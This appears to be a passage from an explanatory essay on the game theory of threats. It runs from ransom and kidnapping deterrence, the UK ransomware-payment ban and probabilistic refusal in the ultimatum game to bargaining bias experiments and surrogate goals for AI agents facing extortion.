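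Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can make a commitment, either by binding itself irrevocably or by putting up a forfeit, as Schelling's buyer did with his bet. It can also work on the target's beliefs, by making it unclear what would be rational for the threatener or by appearing irrational. The target doesn't have to be sure that the threat is real. In the table, the target loses 100 if it pays, and 500 if it refuses and the kidnapper follows through. The expected losses are equal when the probability of follow-through is one in five, so the target should pay if it thinks the probability is higher.

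That break-even probability corresponds to what Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calls the critical risk. Ellsberg's example is a nuclear first strike. Suppose Soviet leaders value peace at 100, striking first at 40 and being struck first at 0. Waiting is better for them unless they think the chance of an American strike is above 60 percent. If the United States moves its missiles to submarines, where a surprise attack cannot destroy them, striking first might be worth only 10, and the critical risk rises to 90 percent. A false alarm would then be less likely to make the Soviet leaders attack.

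Kidnappers want the target's critical risk to be low, and they can lower it by asking for less. If the ransom is 25 instead of 100, the target should pay whenever it sees more than a 5 percent chance of losing the hostage. A kidnapper whose threat is not very believable can therefore still profit from modest demands.

The economist Tim Harford describes a bank robbery in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013). In December 1958 an elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and passed the teller a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it unless the teller filled a bag with money. Throwing it would have gained her only a longer sentence, which might have made it seem safe to refuse, but someone who robs a bank that way may not be thinking about her sentence. The money also belonged to the bank, so the teller had almost nothing to lose by paying. The teller's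 critical risk was therefore close to zero, and the teller paid. When police caught the woman during a later robbery, the glass contained tap water.

Banks responded with locks and alarms that staff could not override. Refusal needs commitment for the same reason that threats do, because a person who has already been threatened may do better by paying. Harford also mentions Richard Posner's point that once a blackmailer reveals an embarrassing secret, the victim has nothing to lose by going to the police, which makes carrying out the threat riskier for the blackmailer.

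### How misjudgment leads to harm

As with Alice and Bob, a mistake by either side can lead to harm. A kidnapper who expects the target to pay one time in three values the threat at 33 − 13 = 20 and goes ahead, even if the target actually pays only one time in ten. If the kidnapper is fully committed to carrying out the threat but the target puts the chance of harm at one in ten, the target will refuse, expecting to lose 50, and will lose 500.

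A policy of refusal can therefore make kidnappings rarer but each one worse. In the example, a kidnapping does five times as much harm to a target that refuses as to one that pays. Unless refusal has other benefits, such as keeping money from the kidnappers, it leaves the target better off only if it prevents more than four in five kidnappings.

Kidnappers must also be able to tell who refuses. If they seize people without knowing where they come from, *q* is the average for everybody they might seize, so one country's refusal hardly changes *q* and gives its citizens no special protection. If the threshold is 1/6 and all other targets are certain to pay, at least five-sixths of potential targets would have to refuse before kidnapping stopped being worthwhile.

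### Evidence from no-concessions policies

The United States adopted its no-concessions policy during a crisis, which Jenkins (2018) describes in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In March 1973 the terrorist group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded the release of several groups of prisoners and of the man who had shot Senator Robert Kennedy. President Nixon said at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the group murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official. The refusal came too late to deter that kidnapping, so any benefit had to come from deterring later ones.

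The later record has no obvious pattern. A University of Maryland database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, including some victims of criminal gangs. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), 48 in the 2000s, and 46 from 2010 to 2016. That is about eight a year, which is too few to reveal a modest effect. The same database lists 149 cases involving Britons, 143 involving French citizens, and 108 involving Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies against concessions, have the most kidnappings, but their citizens may also travel more widely and attract more hostility.

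In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events with some average rate and estimates when that rate shifted. They compared three groups: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay. They estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 percent more over the full period, 1978–2013.

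According to Jenkins's summary of the study, kidnappers won concessions in 23.1 percent of cases involving Americans up to 2000 and in 10.7 percent from 2001 to 2013. The rate for Britons stayed just above 10 percent, while the rate for the ten paying countries rose from 20.2 to 23.8 percent. The groups differ less than the names of their policies suggest. In the threat model, ignoring *k*, a 10.7 percent chance of success makes a kidnapping worthwhile if the prize is more than about 8.3 times the cost of carrying out the threat. At 23.8 percent, the prize needs to be only about 3.2 times that cost. The stricter policy should therefore deter kidnappers whose ratio of prize to cost falls between these figures, but not those who hope for an enormous ransom.

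Todd Sandler, who co-wrote the study, described paying ransom as "trading one for one", because each hostage a government buys back leads to roughly one more kidnapping. He also cautioned that refusing to pay does not protect a country from kidnapping (Horner, 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*). Terrorists kidnapped 84 Americans after 2001, more than people of any other nationality, and Sandler thinks they would have taken many more if the United States had paid.

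*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the think tank New America, reaches a different conclusion. New America used public sources to list 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. It found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens on the list, which included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. But what happened to the hostages differed widely with their country's policy. Jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from European Union countries other than the United Kingdom, compared with 33 percent of Britons and 25 percent of Americans. Among the hostages of ISIS in Syria, all four Americans died, while 14 of the 16 continental Europeans came home.

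Loertscher and Milton found in a 2015 report for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center that jihadists killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of their other Western hostages. But nationality did not seem to affect whom they seized, and many victims just happened to be within reach.

#### Problems with the data

None of these studies measures how many kidnappings a policy prevented. New America compares totals across countries without adjusting for how many citizens of each country were within reach of kidnappers, so its finding is a weak test of deterrence. The totals would not show, for example, if France had fewer citizens at risk than the United States but a higher rate of kidnapping. Single incidents can also distort the totals. In the West Point data, two incidents account for 77 Turkish hostages, and one in Niger accounts for 22 Italians.

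Brandt and colleagues avoid some of these problems by following the same countries over time, but their method has a different weakness. If a kidnapping group grows stronger in a region where many Europeans work, kidnappings of Europeans and ransoms paid for them will both go up, even if the ransoms did not cause the kidnappings. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active after 2001 in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Two of the study's three groups also overlap, because eight of the ten paying countries belong to the European Union, so their similar results are not independent confirmation. Governments that pay also usually deny it, so any classification of countries is uncertain.

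The figures on hostages' fates also have a selection problem, because jihadists were at war with the United States and had reasons to kill Americans whatever Washington offered. France allows a comparison within one country, since it tried to move towards fewer payments and more rescues in 2010. Of the 16 French deaths in New America's database, 12 came after the failed raid that marked the change. But some of those hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisal for them, and France still paid in some cases, so the deaths do not isolate the effect of refusing ransom.

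Brandt and colleagues estimate that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided an 87 percent increase in kidnappings by refusing to pay. If that is right, the policy prevented 87 of every 187 kidnappings, or 47 percent. Suppose that jihadists take 100 Americans and free 25 of them when the government refuses to pay. If it paid, suppose that they would take 187 and free 81 percent, as they do with other Europeans. The number not freed would fall from 75 to about 36. This calculation is rough, since the 87 percent covers all kinds of terrorist kidnapper and Americans might fare worse than Europeans even if their government paid. It also leaves out the people whom terrorists kill with the ransom money. But it shows that a policy can deter many kidnappings and still leave more hostages in captivity or dead.

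### Why refusal may not deter

Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it. In 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador. Guerrillas then seized other diplomats, and the number of prisoners exchanged rose to 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Concessions can quickly raise kidnappers' expectations, but a policy of refusal lowers them only if the kidnappers hear of it, believe it and want what the government is refusing to give.

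Many kidnappers don't know about the US policy of refusing to pay ransom, or don't believe it. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans and probably knew nothing of the policy. Other kidnappers had reason to doubt it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would help free Americans held in Lebanon. Some hostages came home while kidnappers took new ones. The United States also let families, companies and other governments pay for American hostages. Kidnappers who can get money from a hostage's employer have no reason to care whether the US government pays.

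In Argentina in the 1970s, the government's refusal to pay pushed guerrillas towards kidnapping company executives, whose ransoms were paid. Their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The Tupamaros, a guerrilla group in neighbouring Uruguay, needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, which their Argentine counterparts could get from one kidnapping. Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect. Jenkins suggests that a ban may simply lead people to negotiate in secret, and that few would want to prosecute a family for trying to save a relative.

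Some kidnappers don't want a ransom. A group may take hostages for publicity, to discourage foreign investment or to shield itself from bombing. It may also make a demand that it expects the government to reject, so that it can kill the hostage and blame the government. In these cases, refusal doesn't deny the kidnappers what they want.

The most effective deterrent seems to be catching the kidnappers. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, often with help from the FBI, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the kidnappers are likely to go to prison. In the model, *q* is high but so is *k*. Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina had different policies on concessions, but kidnappings declined in all three by the mid-1970s as the authorities crushed the groups responsible, often brutally. It is therefore hard to attribute any decline to a refusal to pay, because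 a government that refuses may also be hunting the kidnappers.

### Banning ransomware payments

Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment for it. It is a newer test of refusing to pay ransom, and it has many more targets than kidnapping. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* compared doing nothing, banning all ransomware payments in the United Kingdom, and banning them only for public bodies and regulated critical infrastructure. The consultation ran from January to April 2025 and drew 273 responses. A majority supported the targeted ban, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but opinions on exemptions were mixed. The Home Office (2025) published the government's response that July.

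On 3 December 2026 the UK government confirmed it would go ahead with the targeted ban on ransomware payments. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says that hospitals, schools, councils and operators of sites such as power stations will not be allowed to pay, and that criminals will have less reason to attack them. The ban is not yet law, and ministers plan to include it in the National Security Bill.

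Such a ban is a stronger commitment than a declared policy. A hospital manager whose systems are down may badly want to pay, like the bank teller, and the threat of sanctions makes that harder. The ban also covers payments to criminals who steal data and threaten to release it (Zorz, 2026, *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*). Businesses outside the ban may still pay. The government had planned to make them notify officials before paying, so that it could block some payments, but it has dropped this idea (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Medium and large organizations will have to report attacks within 72 hours, but need only disclose a payment after making it.

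Attackers may also not know whom the ban covers. The government will tell infrastructure operators privately that it applies to them and, for security reasons, will not publish a full list. A spokesperson did not respond when Martin asked how the ban could deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Hospitals and schools are easy to recognize as covered, but a company that supplies part of the power network might not be.

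There is no evidence yet on what the ban will do, only expert opinion. In early 2025 the defence think tank RUSI held a workshop with 38 participants, mostly senior people from industry, along with regulators and officials. Zorz reports that some doubted a ban would reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunistic and do not single out the United Kingdom. British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total.

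The threat model supports that doubt. Suppose a gang attacks any system it can enter, a quarter of its victims pay, and the ban covers 3 in every 100 of them. If the victims covered by the ban never pay, the gang's chance of payment falls from 25 percent to about 24.3 percent. Leaving files locked takes the gang almost no effort, so the lowest chance of payment at which it will attack depends mainly on the time and money the attack requires. Such a small fall will rarely deter it, and a hospital barred from paying would still lose its files. The ban is more likely to deter gangs that choose their victims carefully, especially if other countries pass similar bans.

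### What refusal leaves in place

Refusing to pay may often fail in practice, but if it succeeds, both sides end up at the default, which is what happens if the extorter does nothing. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes extortion by starting from this default. The victim prefers it to surrendering, and the extorter prefers it to carrying out the threat. In the ransom example, the default is the bottom row of the table, where both sides get 0. If the kidnapper is sure that the target will refuse, the kidnapper makes no threat and the target keeps what it had, without the two having to agree on anything.

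*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that once a kidnapper has made a binding threat, the situation has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. The target would pay up to 500 to prevent the harm, and the kidnapper would rather take almost any payment than lose 20 by inflicting it. They could haggle over the price like Schelling's buyer and seller. The two cases differ in the stage before the threat, when the kidnapper could have left the target alone.

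Alpha and Beta cannot leave each other alone in that way, because nobody owns the 100 units they want and so neither has a share that it would keep if the other did nothing. Suppose that both adopt the rule of never giving in to pressure. Their rules are compatible when applied to ransom demands, because both can refuse to pay and neither loses anything if no threats come. But the rule doesn't tell them how to divide the 100 units until each decides the smallest share it would accept. If both choose 60, each may believe it is standing firm against an unreasonable rival, but their demands still conflict because they total 120.

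A kidnapper who believes that the target will refuse to pay goes away, and both are back where they started. But if Beta believes that Alpha will never take less than 60, Alpha gains a larger share at Beta's expense. Both sides are therefore more tempted to be firm when firmness is more effective for the side that uses it.

Real disputes don't always have a clear default. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* contrasts two superpowers, in a contest that neither can leave and that has no clear default, with a government that won't negotiate with terrorists. Even a hostage-taker may dispute the default. Somebody who seizes a diplomat to free imprisoned comrades may see their imprisonment as the original wrong and their release as merely correcting it. But the diplomat's government can at least say what it would have if nobody threatened it. Beta can say that it is only refusing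 to give up its fair half of the 100 units, but it doesn't have that half yet, and Alpha may not agree that half is fair.

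## Refusing an unfair offer with a set probability

If Alpha offers Beta 40 of the 100 units, Beta can refuse some of the time rather than always or never. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put a rule of this kind into *planecrash*, a work of web fiction in which children learn it while dividing sweets. Samin sets out the rule for bargaining and threats in general in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. A party that follows it accepts unfair offers as often as it can without making them profitable for the other side.

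### The ten-dollar game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who considers only the money offered should accept $1, but proposers who know this will offer $1. Refusing everything below $5 removes the incentive to make such low offers, but it also leaves both with nothing when a proposer offers $4.90 in the honest belief that it is fair.

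Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and gets an offer of $4, which would leave the proposer with $6. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects 6*p*, which is less than $5 as long as *p* is below 5/6. At 83 percent, the proposer averages $4.98 and the responder $3.32. The proposer would have done slightly better by offering $5, while the responder does much better than the nothing it would get by refusing every time. For an offer of *x* dollars, the acceptance probability has to be just under

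5/(10 − *x*),

which for an offer of $1 is 5/9.

The table gives these limits and the acceptance rates of human responders in one study. *Ultimatum game*, a reference article on how different decision theories treat the game, reports those rates.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule (just under) | Responder's average | Average amount wasted | People who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5.00 | $0 | 96% |
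| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 | 79% |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 | 45% |
| $2 | 62% | $1.25 | $3.75 | 27% |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 | 20% |

The probability of accepting $4 must be just under 5/6 because at exactly 5/6 a proposer would do equally well on average by offering $4 or $5, and would have no reason to avoid the lower offer. The children in the story therefore accept slightly less often than the formula allows, and go a little further below its limit as offers get worse. They don't mean this as retaliation. A child whose offer fails knows that the other child was only following the rule, and that the low offer could have been an honest mistake.

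Other rules also remove the incentive to make low offers. A reader of Samin's post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the fraction offered, so a responder would accept $4 40 percent of the time and $1 10 percent of the time. The proposer still does best by offering $5. Samin replied that under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts low offers as often as possible without rewarding the proposer for making them, so less money is lost to refusals.

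Human responders reject unfair offers more often than the rule requires. At the rates in the table, a proposer averages $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and only $3.15 by offering $3. *Ultimatum game* suggests a reason. If a responder accepts $3 with 70 percent probability, a proposer who offers it averages $4.90, slightly less than the $5 from an accepted even split. But some responders may be softer and accept $3 with 90 percent probability, which raises the proposer's average to $6.30. If proposers can't tell the two types apart, offering $3 is more profitable than an even split once more than 1 in 14 responders are soft. A national policy of refusing ransom has the same weakness, since it does little to protect citizens whose nationality kidnappers don't know.

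### Chicken and ransom

The same calculation works when a refusal leaves the other side with something other than zero. Let *F* be the other side's payoff from a fair outcome, *G* its payoff if you give in to its demand, and *D* its payoff if you don't. Making the demand is unprofitable if you give in with a probability below

(*F* − *D*)/(*G* − *D*).

Samin's example is a game of Chicken in which a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, the one who swerves gets −1, and both get −100 if they crash. The fair outcome is to toss a coin for who swerves, which gives each driver an average of 2. If one driver commits to going straight, the other should swerve with a probability just under (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97 percent. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the coin toss.

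Against an undeterrable opponent, who will go straight no matter what, a driver who follows the rule averages about −4, while one who never swerves gets −100. A driver who always swerves gets −1, because every opponent takes advantage by going straight. If all the opponents who can be deterred would agree to the coin toss, following the rule beats always swerving as long as fewer than about half of all opponents are undeterrable. Never swerving beats the rule only if fewer than about 3 percent are.

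The rule helps much less against the kidnapper from the previous section. The fair outcome is no kidnapping, so *F* is 0 and the formula gives the same limit of 1/6 as before. The target loses 100 when it pays and 500 when it doesn't. Its average loss is about 433, compared with 500 under flat refusal. If a threatener lost nothing by making or carrying out a threat, the rule would be the same as flat refusal.

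The target also has to know roughly what the other side stands to gain and lose. If the target knows nothing about this, Samin advises not giving in at all. A reader objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car should obviously swerve, without knowing anything about payoffs. Samin agreed about natural boulders, but would not swerve for one that somebody rolled to make drivers swerve. By the same reasoning, Samin would pay rent to a landlord who would otherwise evict the tenant and let the flat to someone else, because the landlord wouldn't be evicting the tenant just to extract a payment.

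This gives an extorter a reason to appear unable to negotiate, like a boulder. Another reader pointed out that companies already do something similar when they have customer service staff with no authority to discuss terms handle complaints. Refusing to deal with such intermediaries works only if people can recognize them and know who sent them.

### Using the rule in practice

Real negotiators can usually make another offer after a refusal, so a proposer can gain by starting low. Suppose a proposer first offers $1 out of $10, and the responder accepts half the time. If the responder refuses, the proposer offers $5, which the responder accepts. The proposer averages $7 and the responder $3. Samin suggests rejecting every offer until the other side won't improve it, and only then letting chance decide whether to accept, with no more offers after that.

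However, a final refusal can waste good deals. The proposer may come back with a better offer because its alternative turned out worse than it expected, or because one side has learned more about what the goods are worth. The responder often can't tell such an offer from a tactic. The reader who raised the problem knew of no strategy that allowed honest second offers without also rewarding dishonest ones.

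*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the rule at work. An employee who led a risk analytics team told their boss in advance how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating: 100 percent for the top rating, 90 percent for an average one, 70 percent for below average and 50 percent for being put on an improvement plan. The employee received an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed.

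The boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered a way to verify it, but the company didn't think that was necessary. Without trust or a way to verify the roll, a party could claim to follow the rule but accept any offer that was in its interest, and a counterpart who suspected this would have no reason to improve its offer. The company was also used to thinking in probabilities, and one reader warned that an employee who made the same announcement elsewhere could lose colleagues' trust.

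### When both sides think they are owed 60

So far the responder has had a clear idea of the fair outcome, and the proposer has had no rival idea. Now suppose that Alpha and Beta each sincerely believe they are owed 60 of the 100 units. Alpha proposes to keep 60 and give Beta 40. Beta believes Alpha is owed only 40, so Beta accepts with a probability just under 40/60, or 2/3. About a third of their encounters fail, although neither side means to coerce the other. On average, Alpha gets just under 40 units, Beta gets just under 27, and about 33 are lost.

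If failure means a war that leaves each side at *d* = −100, Beta can safely accept with a probability just under (40 + 100)/(60 + 100), or 7/8. About one encounter in eight ends in war, but each war leaves the pair 300 units worse off than a settlement, so they lose an average of about 37.5 units per encounter. In general, Beta's chance of refusing is 20/(60 − *d*), the same fraction as in the Nash demand game.

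Under this rule, the failure rate depends on how far apart the two standards are, whereas flat refusal would make every encounter described below fail. When one side makes a single offer and failure leaves both with nothing, about 4 percent of encounters fail if each side thinks it is owed 51, 18 percent if each claims 55, and two-thirds if each claims 75. The two AIs that committed to different bargaining solutions in the earlier example wanted 60 and 50. If the second followed this rule instead of punishing every demand above its own standard, they would fail to agree one time in six.

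A refusal meant to deter unfair offers may look like a threat to a party that made its offer in good faith. In a discussion of *review planecrash*, a defender of the rule replies that each side is only refusing to let the other get more than it considers fair, and that the other side would want to do the same. This may make a refusal less insulting, but the 33 units are still lost.

In Yudkowsky's story, the children play many times and refuse less often as they come to share an idea of fairness. Samin doubts that adult agents should adjust their standards like this when they meet strangers with very different minds, and thinks they certainly shouldn't adjust them towards an unequal split. If Beta lowered its standard every time Alpha refused, Alpha would have a reason to refuse more. Another reader pointed out that the rule may waste little when two people divide $10 but a great deal in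 real disputes, where there is much more to disagree about. Without some adjustment, the rule could be almost as bad as never giving in.

### Mock lawsuits

People can hold incompatible ideas of fairness without being greedy. In a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis, people learned that one worker had earned $25 for 7 hours and had to say what another should get for 10 hours. On average, those who imagined working the 10 hours themselves thought $35.24 was fair, while those who imagined the other person working them thought $30.29 was fair.

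In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) studied the same bias in bargaining, using a lawsuit they and their colleagues had developed for earlier experiments. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both participants read the same 27 pages of testimony and other evidence. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what a judge who had read the same file would award, and said what settlement would be fair. Participants could earn money or course credit for accurate guesses.

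Each pair had 30 minutes to settle. They made sealed offers every five minutes, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they never agreed, the plaintiff got the judge's award of $30,560. Both sides therefore had a strong reason to settle early. But in the earlier experiments, the plaintiffs had predicted an award almost twice as large, on average, as the defendants did.

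*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) tested whether taking a side caused the disagreement. Participants learned their role either before or after reading the case. Those who learned it before reading judged fairness more in their own favour and settled less often. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) that people evaluate evidence selectively once they know which side they are on. According to Spamann (2024), Hippel and Hoeppner replicated the experiments in 2019.

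The 1997 experiment tried to remove the bias. It involved 98 business students in 49 pairs, and in 23 of the pairs both participants had to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining:

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between predicted awards | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Simply telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier research. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

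These lawsuits only partly resemble Alpha and Beta's dispute. The participants disagreed about what the judge would do as well as about what was fair, and a plaintiff who expects $50,000 in court has reason to reject $35,000 even without a view about fairness. They also hadn't committed to their demands, so they could back down as their legal bills grew, and most of them eventually settled. Parties that had committed to their first idea of fairness might have settled less often.

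The participants were students, but professionals seem to have similar biases. Babcock and Loewenstein found self-serving ideas of fairness in talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Lawyers' predictions about their cases also favour their own side, although Spamann notes that this could be partly because lawyers choose which side to work for. Gaechter and Riedl argue that standards also conflict because negotiators treat custom, the status quo and old claims as a kind of moral property, which influences them whatever their legal rights.

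The experiments suggest an addition to Yudkowsky's rule. A party could settle on its standard of fairness before it knows which side it will be on, or consider the case against its own claim. If this lowered both claims from 60 to 52, each side would accept the other's offer about 92 percent of the time instead of 67 percent.

### Will the other side respond?

Samin hopes that the rule, besides softening refusals, will lead sufficiently capable agents to coordinate on fair outcomes and almost never threaten each other or race to commit. On this view, an agent considering a threat will look at its target, see that the threat would earn it less than cooperating, and decide not to make it. Committing first won't help either, because the target accepts a given offer with the same probability whatever led to it.

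The argument relies on logical decision theory, a family of acausal theories in which an agent considers that others may have predicted its reasoning before they acted. A responder can then reject $4, even after it has been offered, because a policy of sometimes rejecting unfair offers attracts better ones. But according to *Ultimatum game*, nobody has formally derived the rule from any plausible decision theory. The rule's support comes from the arithmetic, which assumes that the other side knows the policy and chooses the best reply to it.

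DiGiovanni challenges that assumption in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, which calls this kind of approach the "Fair Policy". The policy solves bargaining only if virtually every capable agent adopts it or the others choose their own policies in response to it. But an agent that adopts the Fair Policy avoids basing that choice on the other side's policy, because doing so would let the other side exploit it. The other side may refuse to adapt for the same reason.

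Suppose Alpha locked in a demand for 60 before it had learned anything about Beta, thinking that nine out of ten counterparts would accept 40. Beta turns out to follow the rule, with 50 as its fair share. It accepts with a probability just under 5/6, and about one time in six they both get nothing. Alpha therefore averages just under 50, slightly less than if it had asked for half. Samin is right that the demand didn't benefit Alpha against Beta, but Alpha expected an average of about 59 when it made the commitment, and Beta's policy couldn't change that decision because Alpha hadn't seen it.

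A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* raised the same difficulty. A responder announces its acceptance probabilities, and the proposer answers that it chose its offer before learning whom it would face. The responder must then decide whether to go through with a refusal that can no longer affect this offer.

Samin answers that the refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to lock in the offer. If Alpha had expected more counterparts like Beta, it would have asked for less. This requires Alpha to have a fairly accurate idea of the kinds of agents it might meet, though it need not have examined Beta itself. The ultimatum game provides some evidence that proposers respond to the refusals they expect. About 85 percent of human proposers offer at least $4 of the $10, which makes sense given how often people reject less. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that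 language models sometimes offer surprisingly large shares, and that these apparently altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection. But dividing $10 is a familiar problem with an obvious fair answer, and a first encounter between powerful AIs might be unfamiliar and have no obvious fair answer.

A critic of Samin's post describes the problem as symmetric. The target and the threatener each want a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, so that the other side will adapt to it, either by making no threat or by giving in. Cooperation between targets might break the symmetry in their favour, but other factors could favour the threateners. After its author found the flaw described earlier, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed only that its penalties might still limit the damage from small overlaps. Yudkowsky's rule is also easier to defend as a way to limit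 the damage from unfair demands than as a guarantee that nobody will make them.

### Threats and demands compared

DiGiovanni's objection applies to both kinds of commitment, but a threatener has less reason than a rival claimant to ignore the other side's policy. In a threat conflict, *F* is usually the threatener's payoff at the default, which the target can often work out without the threatener's agreement. A threatener that adapts to a policy of refusal loses only the chance to profit from coercion. If it is unsure about the target, it can avoid the risk by making no threat.

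In a demand conflict, the two sides disagree about *F* itself. If Alpha always made its best reply to Beta's policy, it would offer whatever Beta called fair. Beta could then call 90 units fair, and Alpha would offer 90, because any lower offer would earn Alpha slightly less than 10 on average. Alpha therefore has a good reason not to always adapt to Beta's policy, even if it has no wish to exploit anybody.

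Alpha can also use the rule to protect itself. If it thinks 50 is fair and Beta insists on 90, it can offer 90 with a probability just under 5/9 and otherwise make an offer that Beta will reject. Beta then averages just under 50. *Ultimatum game* argues on this basis that neither side benefits from exaggerating what it considers fair. This is an advantage over rules that reward the more stubborn side. But the rule removes only the incentive to exaggerate, so two parties that honestly disagree about what is fair will still fail to reach some deals.

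Refusing with a set probability does worse than always accepting when a counterpart really does ignore the policy. Suppose Beta thinks 50 is fair, and some of its counterparts have irrevocably demanded 60 while the rest will offer 50 in response to its policy. If Beta always accepted 40, they would all demand 60. The policy gets Beta an average of about 33 from the committed counterparts and 50 from the others, which beats always accepting 40 as long as fewer than 60 percent are committed. Flat refusal beats always accepting only if fewer than 20 percent are committed. In the ransom example, the policy beats always paying only if fewer than about 23 percent of would-be kidnappers ignore it, compared with 20 percent for flat refusal.

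Beta can therefore use the rule in a dispute over shares even if it suspects that DiGiovanni is right about many of its counterparts. The rule gives a target of kidnappers little protection unless nearly all the kidnappers take it into account. And when a breakdown means war, even a low failure rate may be too high. If *d* is −100 and Alpha has locked in 60 against Beta's standard of 50, Beta can accept almost 15 times in 16, but the remaining encounter still ends in a war that leaves the two of them 300 units worse off in total than a deal would.

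## Surrogate goals tested in language-model agents

Under any policy of refusing threats, whether the agent always refuses or refuses with some probability, a committed threatener will still carry out some threats. A surrogate goal is meant to make those cases harmless. It is an extra goal that an agent protects as strongly as a real one, so that threateners target it instead, but whose failure does the agent no harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post a year later.

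The example in that post comes from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. An agent that cares strongly about survival decides to care just as much about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extorter who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If the agent refuses and the extorter follows through, the extorter makes the sphere and the agent survives.

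### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

Oesterheld and colleagues use a more practical surrogate goal. In their version of the advertising example, Bob lets an AI agent respond to Alice and makes the agent care as much about her burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money.

As before, let Bob's departure from the local market be worth $400 to Alice. Suppose also that leaving would cost Bob $300 and that the advertisements would cost him $500. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell, and 0 is what each gets if she makes no threat:

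| | Alice threatens to buy advertisements | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's agent gives in** | 400, −300 | 400, −300 |
| **Bob's agent refuses** | −100, −500 | −100, 0 |

The two columns differ only in what Bob loses when his agent refuses. The agent still acts as if burned money cost Bob $500, so it gives in to both threats equally often. If it gives in 40 percent of the time, Alice expects 0.4 × 400 − 0.6 × 100 = $100 from either threat. Bob's expected loss falls from 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 500 = $420 to 0.4 × 300 = $120.

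The remaining $120 comes from giving in, which a surrogate goal is not supposed to change. Alice still takes the market 40 percent of the time and can use what she gains to threaten somebody else. If Bob told his agent to ignore all threats to burn money because they can't hurt him, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements.

Unlike a commitment to refuse, a surrogate goal takes nothing away from Alice, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also needs to know less about her. He would need to know roughly what she stands to gain and lose to refuse with the right probability, and he would have to guess how she would otherwise have behaved to pay her a fixed sum for leaving him alone. With a surrogate goal, he only has to make his agent respond to a threat against that goal as it would to a threat against his real goals.

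### What the threatener must believe and pay

The surrogate goal works only if Alice knows about it and believes it is real. Otherwise, she will threaten advertisements as before. Bob's agent still cares about his business and will respond as it would have without the surrogate goal, so Bob is no worse off.

But the agent has a reason to keep its new goal secret, because anyone who learns about it can use it for extortion. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. AI systems may find it easier than people to prove that they have a surrogate goal, since a threatener might be able to simulate the agent faithfully, and developers could build in the goal from the start.

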